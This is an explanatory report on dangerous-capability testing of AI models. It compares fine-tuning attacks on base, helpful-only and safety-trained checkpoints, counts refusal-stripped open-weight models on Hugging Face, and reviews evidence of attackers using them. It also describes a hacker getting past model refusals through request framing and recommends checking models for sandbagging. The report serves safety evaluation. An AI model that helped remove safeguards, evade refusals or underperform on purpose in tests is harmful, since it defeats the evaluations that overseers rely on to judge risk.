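A thief could steal any version of the model that the company has stored. Anthropic, for example, had several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, and someone who stole one would have few or no refusals to train away. But a helpful-only snapshot may be older and weaker than the final model, as Anthropic suspected with Mythos 5.1. A competent thief might then prefer to train the refusals out of the final model, so the developer has to test both.

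Ordinary access can include more than the public version. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a seller offering accounts from programmes meant for vetted security teams for $140 to $600. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were genuine. Even so, a developer that offers vetted customers a less filtered version should test it as well as the public one.

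### How common are stripped models?

Attackers who want an open-weight model without refusals can often download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, for versions with refusals removed that were published between January 2024 and March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. After a tool that automates the removal came out in late 2025, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

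Other counts differ because they define a stripped model differently:

- *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already identified 11,598 uncensored models on the site.
- WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models with refusals removed by editing the weights, up from about 600 in 2024.
- The broadest count, from the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, is more than 29,000 repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards. It appears in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

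None of these figures counts distinct models. 10a Labs counted repositories, which may hold the same weights, and relied on a single pass by an AI classifier whose results nobody checked by hand. The maker of one tool for removing guardrails claims 13 million downloads of models made with it, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. But *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open models, warns that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate such totals, especially for small models.

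How quickly stripped versions appear matters more for testing than exactly how many there are. Tech Against Terrorism found that stripped versions of popular open-weight models appear less than three days after release. Taking them down from one site has limited effect. An account that had published 936 of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies survive elsewhere. A developer publishing weights should therefore assume that even an attacker with no technical skill will have a version that rarely refuses.

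An average uncensored model from the internet would be a poor choice for an upper-bound test. 10a Labs cites an earlier study in which uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. About 41% of the repositories in its own collection hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit home computers but are far less capable than the largest open models.

### Are attackers using them?

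There is much less evidence of stripped models being used in actual attacks. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model, and its classifier labelled 411 of them explicitly malicious. These counts don't show whether anyone has used the applications to cause harm. Stripped models also have legitimate uses in security research, where refusals can hinder defenders. Hugging Face told CBS News that it had turned to Chinese open-weight models to investigate a hack of its servers because closed models refused to help.

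Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied. WXXI News mentions an anonymous user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model.

Security companies disagree about how far criminals have moved towards running their own AI models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that criminals were increasingly interested in doing so but had made limited use of such models. Fine-tuning remained an aspiration, and commercial models were still more productive. ReliaQuest sees a shift towards uncensored open-weight models, because many forum users value reliability and control more than the best performance. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* reports that forum users have advertised for specialists to fine-tune uncensored models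 on attack data. These advertisements show demand for the kind of fine-tuning that developers simulate, but not that anyone has done it well.

Some apparent examples of people misusing models stripped of their safety training don't show that this happened. A criminal toolkit that its sellers advertised as a private, self-hosted AI actually ran on commercial products, including Google's Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a covert influence operation that used locally run models, but doesn't say that anyone had removed their safety training.

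Misuse through ordinary access is much better documented. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Lawfare describes a hacker who met very little resistance from two safety-trained commercial models because he framed his requests well. However, the difference in evidence may reflect what investigators can see as much as what attackers prefer, because nobody can count what people do with a model on their own computers.

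The preference could also change quickly. In late 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The present evidence suggests that most attackers will do little fine-tuning of their own, but it can't support an upper-bound claim, which has to cover the few who would do more.

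### Can fine-tuning stand in for other attacks?

The last row of the access table recommends fine-tuning even when attackers can't fine-tune the model, because a developer can't try every prompt and someone may later find one that works better than any in the test. If fine-tuning usually reveals at least as much capability as the best prompts do, testing a fine-tuned model reduces the risk of underestimating what undiscovered prompts could elicit.

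Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared fine-tuning attacks with prompt attacks on 65 versions of one small Llama model, all trained to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology. They used the biology questions in WMDP to measure how much of that knowledge each attack recovered. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 versions when compared with a private UK AI Security Institute prompt attack that most of the team could not see.

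Fine-tuned scores were therefore usually cautious estimates of what prompts could achieve, tending to be too high rather than too low, but there were exceptions. The original Llama model, which was not among the 65 and had no suppressed knowledge to recover, was one of the clearest. It scored 70% before any attack, 75% with the best prompt attack and 71% with the best attack that changed its weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning seems to have its largest advantage over prompting when earlier training has hidden a capability. A helpful-only checkpoint should have little hidden, so a developer needs to try strong prompts and tools as well as fine-tuning.

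Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to get harmful answers from nine other Llama models, most trained to refuse. But all the models in the study derive from the same 8-billion-parameter assistant, and multiple-choice biology questions are very different from long tasks with tools. The results justify using fine-tuning as an additional cautious test for closed models, but they don't show that its score is a guaranteed maximum.

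### Fine-tuning all three checkpoints

A developer can find out which checkpoint is the best starting point by fine-tuning the base, helpful-only and safety-trained checkpoints of one model on the same data with the same amount of compute. Each checkpoint should also get the same number of trial runs to find suitable training settings, because settings that suit a finished assistant may work badly for a base model. The developer should choose those settings using questions that are not in the final test, then give all three fine-tuned models the same final test with the same tools.

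If the comparison is meant to represent an attacker with a fixed budget, any anti-refusal training should count against the helpful-only model's share of that budget. For an upper-bound claim, the developer can leave this training uncounted.

Suppose the final test has 200 items and produces these invented results. The two assistants' starting scores come from the earlier compliance example, where the models differed only in how often they refused.

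| Starting checkpoint | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 24% | 61% | 37 points |
| Helpful-only | 59% | 66% | 7 points |
| Base | 20% | 58% | 38 points |

Fine-tuning improved the base model the most and the helpful-only model the least, but the helpful-only model still scored highest and the base model lowest. The helpful-only model's score is therefore the one to use for an upper-bound claim.

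The results do not establish that the helpful-only checkpoint is the better start. With *n* items and final scores *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*).

With scores of 61% and 66% on 200 items, the five-point lead has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 14 points. At the same scores, the test would need about 740 items for the lead to be twice its standard error.

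The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, which overstates the standard error when both models answer the same questions. If the helpful-only model got 20 items right that the other model got wrong, and the reverse happened on 10 items, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. The lead would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Adding more test questions can't correct for luck in training, such as the nine-point difference between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues saw. To learn which starting version is better in general, the developer should therefore repeat each run several times.

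Compliance rates can help to explain the helpful-only model's lead. If the fine-tuned safety-trained model attempted 184 of the 200 items and got 122 right, and the helpful-only model attempted 198 and got 132 right, their accuracy on attempted items would be almost equal, at 66.3% and 66.7%. The safety-trained model's remaining refusals could then account for nearly all of the lead. The developer should remove those refusals and test again, since an attacker could do the same. If both models had attempted 198 items, the lead would have to come from a difference in accuracy or from chance.

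### Why the highest score is probably too high

Reporting the best of three scores favours lucky results, as does Anthropic's practice of reporting the highest score from several snapshots. This could produce most of the result in the example. Suppose all three fine-tuned models had a true score of 62%. On 200 items, each measured score would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the three scores would average about 65%. Using the same questions for all three models would make the errors more alike and reduce the bias, but wouldn't normally remove it.

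To correct for this, the developer can choose the model that scores best on one set of questions and retest it on a new set. The second score is free of the selection effect because the new questions weren't used to choose the model. Retesting matters most when the highest score is just above the danger threshold, because without it the developer may restrict a model over a lucky run.

A retested score still has ordinary measurement error. For example, a score of 66% on 200 new items has a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 71.5%. If the threshold is 70%, the developer can't confidently say that this fine-tuned model is below it, let alone one that a more skilled attacker might produce.

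### Checks for each model

The final scores are comparable only if the developer knows why each model got items wrong. All three models need the same four checks before and after fine-tuning.

- *Compliance rate* on the capability test itself, with vague or partial answers counted separately.
- *Coherence*, which someone should judge by reading a sample of the answers.
- *General capability* on harmless tasks, including some from the same field as the dangerous ones.
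- *Sandbagging*, which the developer can look for in the transcripts and by comparing the models on items that all of them attempt.

The second and third checks have to include written answers, because a developer who looks only at multiple-choice results could mistake a broken model for a safe one. One model that Che and colleagues tested seemed to resist every attack, never scoring above 36% on the dangerous biology questions, when guessing would get about 25%. It also lost only 10 percentage points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But it could barely write, scoring 0.12 on a test of long answers where the original Llama scored 0.78.

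If a model fails a check, the developer should fix the problem and repeat the run.

### Is the comparison worth the cost?

Three full fine-tuning runs use about three times as much computing as one, and repeated runs use more. This is a serious objection to fine-tuning all three versions at the scale of the attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It matters less for smaller tests, where the main expense is often the data, the test questions and the experts who grade the answers, all of which the three models can share.

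A developer can also start with short runs. If each of the three versions gets 10% of the full budget and only the best gets a new full run, the total is 130% of a single run's budget instead of 300%. However, the early leader might not score highest after a full run. A safety-trained or base model may start slowly because it first has to learn to answer, so the developer should also give a second model a full run if that model's score is still rising steeply.

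Some developers don't need to fine-tune every version. If one version exceeds the danger threshold after fine-tuning and a retest confirms the result, fine-tuning the others can't change the model's classification. A company that releases only a finished assistant and has not filtered its training data can usually leave out the base checkpoint.

### Is it safe to make a helpful-only model?

A helpful-only checkpoint is dangerous to keep. Anyone who steals it gets a model that already complies with harmful requests, without the loss of ability that clumsily removing safety training can cause. Employees could also misuse it, and testing may give a misaligned model access to tools.

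Once an open-weight model is public, its helpful-only checkpoint adds little risk, because others will probably remove the safety training and publish the result within days. Before release, or if the developer withholds the model because of the test results, the checkpoint needs the same protection as any other dangerous model.

For closed models, the objection is stronger. A thief who stole the safety-trained weights could remove the refusals, so stealing the helpful-only copy instead may save only a little time and expertise. But if that copy is more capable than anything the thief could make, or sits on a less secure system, it increases the harm a theft could do. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access weights on their own, and having staff work through interfaces that the company can secure. A developer could also run the tests on an isolated system and then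 delete the checkpoint, keeping the data and settings needed to rebuild it. Deletion makes later checks harder, so the developer should finish all checks, including those by outside evaluators, before deleting it.

A developer that refuses to make a helpful-only model also takes a risk, because it may release a model without knowing what it can do. If the safety-trained checkpoint refuses almost nothing in a test, as with gpt-oss in cybersecurity, it can give nearly the same information, and the developer may not need the riskier helpful-only model.

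### How cautious is too cautious?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker would is probably too conservative and an inefficient way to improve safety. The developer might do more good by spending that time on better safeguards, and overestimating a model's dangerous capabilities could keep a useful model from the public.

This is a good argument against unlimited spending on fine-tuning, but a much weaker one against starting from a model without refusals. The same document says that to put an upper bound on risk, developers should test models whose capabilities are not suppressed by safeguards. Attackers also demonstrably remove refusals, so doing the same is part of matching their effort. The objection is stronger against using a helpful-only checkpoint built with private data, or a training budget that no realistic attacker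 could afford.

Che and colleagues defend a margin of safety by comparing models to buildings, which engineers design to withstand several times the expected load. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can measure loads and materials, while nobody knows how much fine-tuning future attackers will do. But that uncertainty is also a reason for some margin. Shah and colleagues cite work in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times. They warn that a developer may release a model and only later learn of a technique that makes it dangerous.

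Developers can at least state their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 75% for matching its elicitation methods to the resources of possible attackers. According to the review, the framework should give more detail on those resources and on how much computing power the company uses for fine-tuning. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether an estimate is cautious or just based on different assumptions about the attacker.

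A developer can avoid much of the dispute over which version to fine-tune by reporting two scores, one from the version that represents what an attacker would start with and one from the more cautious choice. If both scores are on the same side of the danger threshold, the choice between them doesn't affect the decision. If only the cautious score is above it, the right response depends on whether the developer could reverse the release. A company that runs the model as a service can begin with restricted access and tighten its safeguards if attackers do better than expected. A company that publishes the weights can't take them back, so it has more reason to act on the cautious score.
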